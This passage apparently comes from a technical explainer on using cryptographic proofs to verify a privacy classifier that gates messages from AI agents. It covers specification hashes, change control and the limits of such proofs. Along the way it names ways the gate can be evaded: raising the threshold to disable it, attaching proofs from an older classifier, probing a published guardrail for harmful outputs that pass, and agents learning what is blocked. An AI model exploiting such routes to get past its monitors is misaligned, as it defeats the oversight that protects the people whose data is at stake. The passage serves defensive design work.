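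A proof is therefore mainly useful if the weights are secret, but Sable doesn't yet keep them secret. Each of its proofs reveals a little about the computation, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would disclose a secret model. FlashProve hides the weights, but one commitment can support at most 688,127 batches of proofs. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design without such a limit, in which the prover also never reads the parts of the model that weren't used for the input.

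### Fixing the version and controlling changes

All of this evidence refers to a specified computation, so someone has to write the specification before the first batch. For the privacy classifier, it has to cover:

- the weights, as a hash or a commitment
- the threshold, including what happens at exactly 0.5
- the prompt, if the classifier is a language model, and which answers count as a yes
- the way a message is turned into numbers
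- the rounding rules and the software version
- the source of any randomness, so that nobody can pick a convenient result.

The fourth item is easy to overlook. A computer can store the "ë" in "Zoë" as one character or as an "e" followed by two dots. Both look the same on a bank statement, but the classifier may score them differently. If the software cuts messages off after 100 characters, the classifier can correctly score the text it receives and still miss personal data that comes later.

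The finance office signs the specification and publishes its hash. Every piece of evidence must include this hash, a hash of the batch, and the batch's position in the log. Otherwise a faulty leader could attach a genuine proof about a different message, or one made with an older and weaker classifier. Public registers can serve the same purpose between companies. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) mentions ERC-7992, a standard for registering models on a blockchain and checking proofs of their outputs.

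If the classifier runs on a provider's server, the office can't keep the weights fixed unless the provider commits to them. Solberg points out that the customer of such a service receives only text, and can't tell which model wrote it or whether the provider compressed the weights more than it advertised.

Changes to the specification should go through the log, like new versions of the supplier list. The finance office signs the new specification and states the log position at which it takes effect. Requiring a second signature, for example from the privacy officer, would be sensible, because anyone who can raise the threshold above the highest possible score can switch off the privacy condition without compromising any validator.

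Wu and colleagues let an operations team add requirements to a policy but not weaken them. The same rule works for the threshold, since lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 can only cause more messages to be blocked. It doesn't work for replacing the weights, because even a much better classifier will probably pass some messages that the old one blocked. The team that runs the agents could add a second classifier and have the gate block whatever either one flags, but only the finance office should be able to replace the first. The finance office would also have to calibrate the replacement before using it.

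### A correct computation of a wrong answer

If the classifier gives "refund for Mrs Okafor's physiotherapy" a score of 0.31, a perfect proof shows only that the specified model, with the specified weights, gives this message that score. All seven validators can check the proof, and the gate will let the message through, even if the score is wrong. The proof also doesn't show that the inputs were true.

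In Jin and colleagues' guardrail experiment, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe messages, and 41% of the messages it flagged were harmless. Nearly half of the unsafe messages could therefore have passed with a genuine attestation that the guardrail had run. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising such an attestation as proof of safety.

They also point out that publishing the guardrail's code, which users need to check its hash, lets a malicious developer study it and look for harmful responses that pass. Proofs that hide the weights would make this harder, and for the finance office that may be the best reason to use them. The proofs wouldn't prevent it entirely, because the agents still learn which of their messages the gate blocks.
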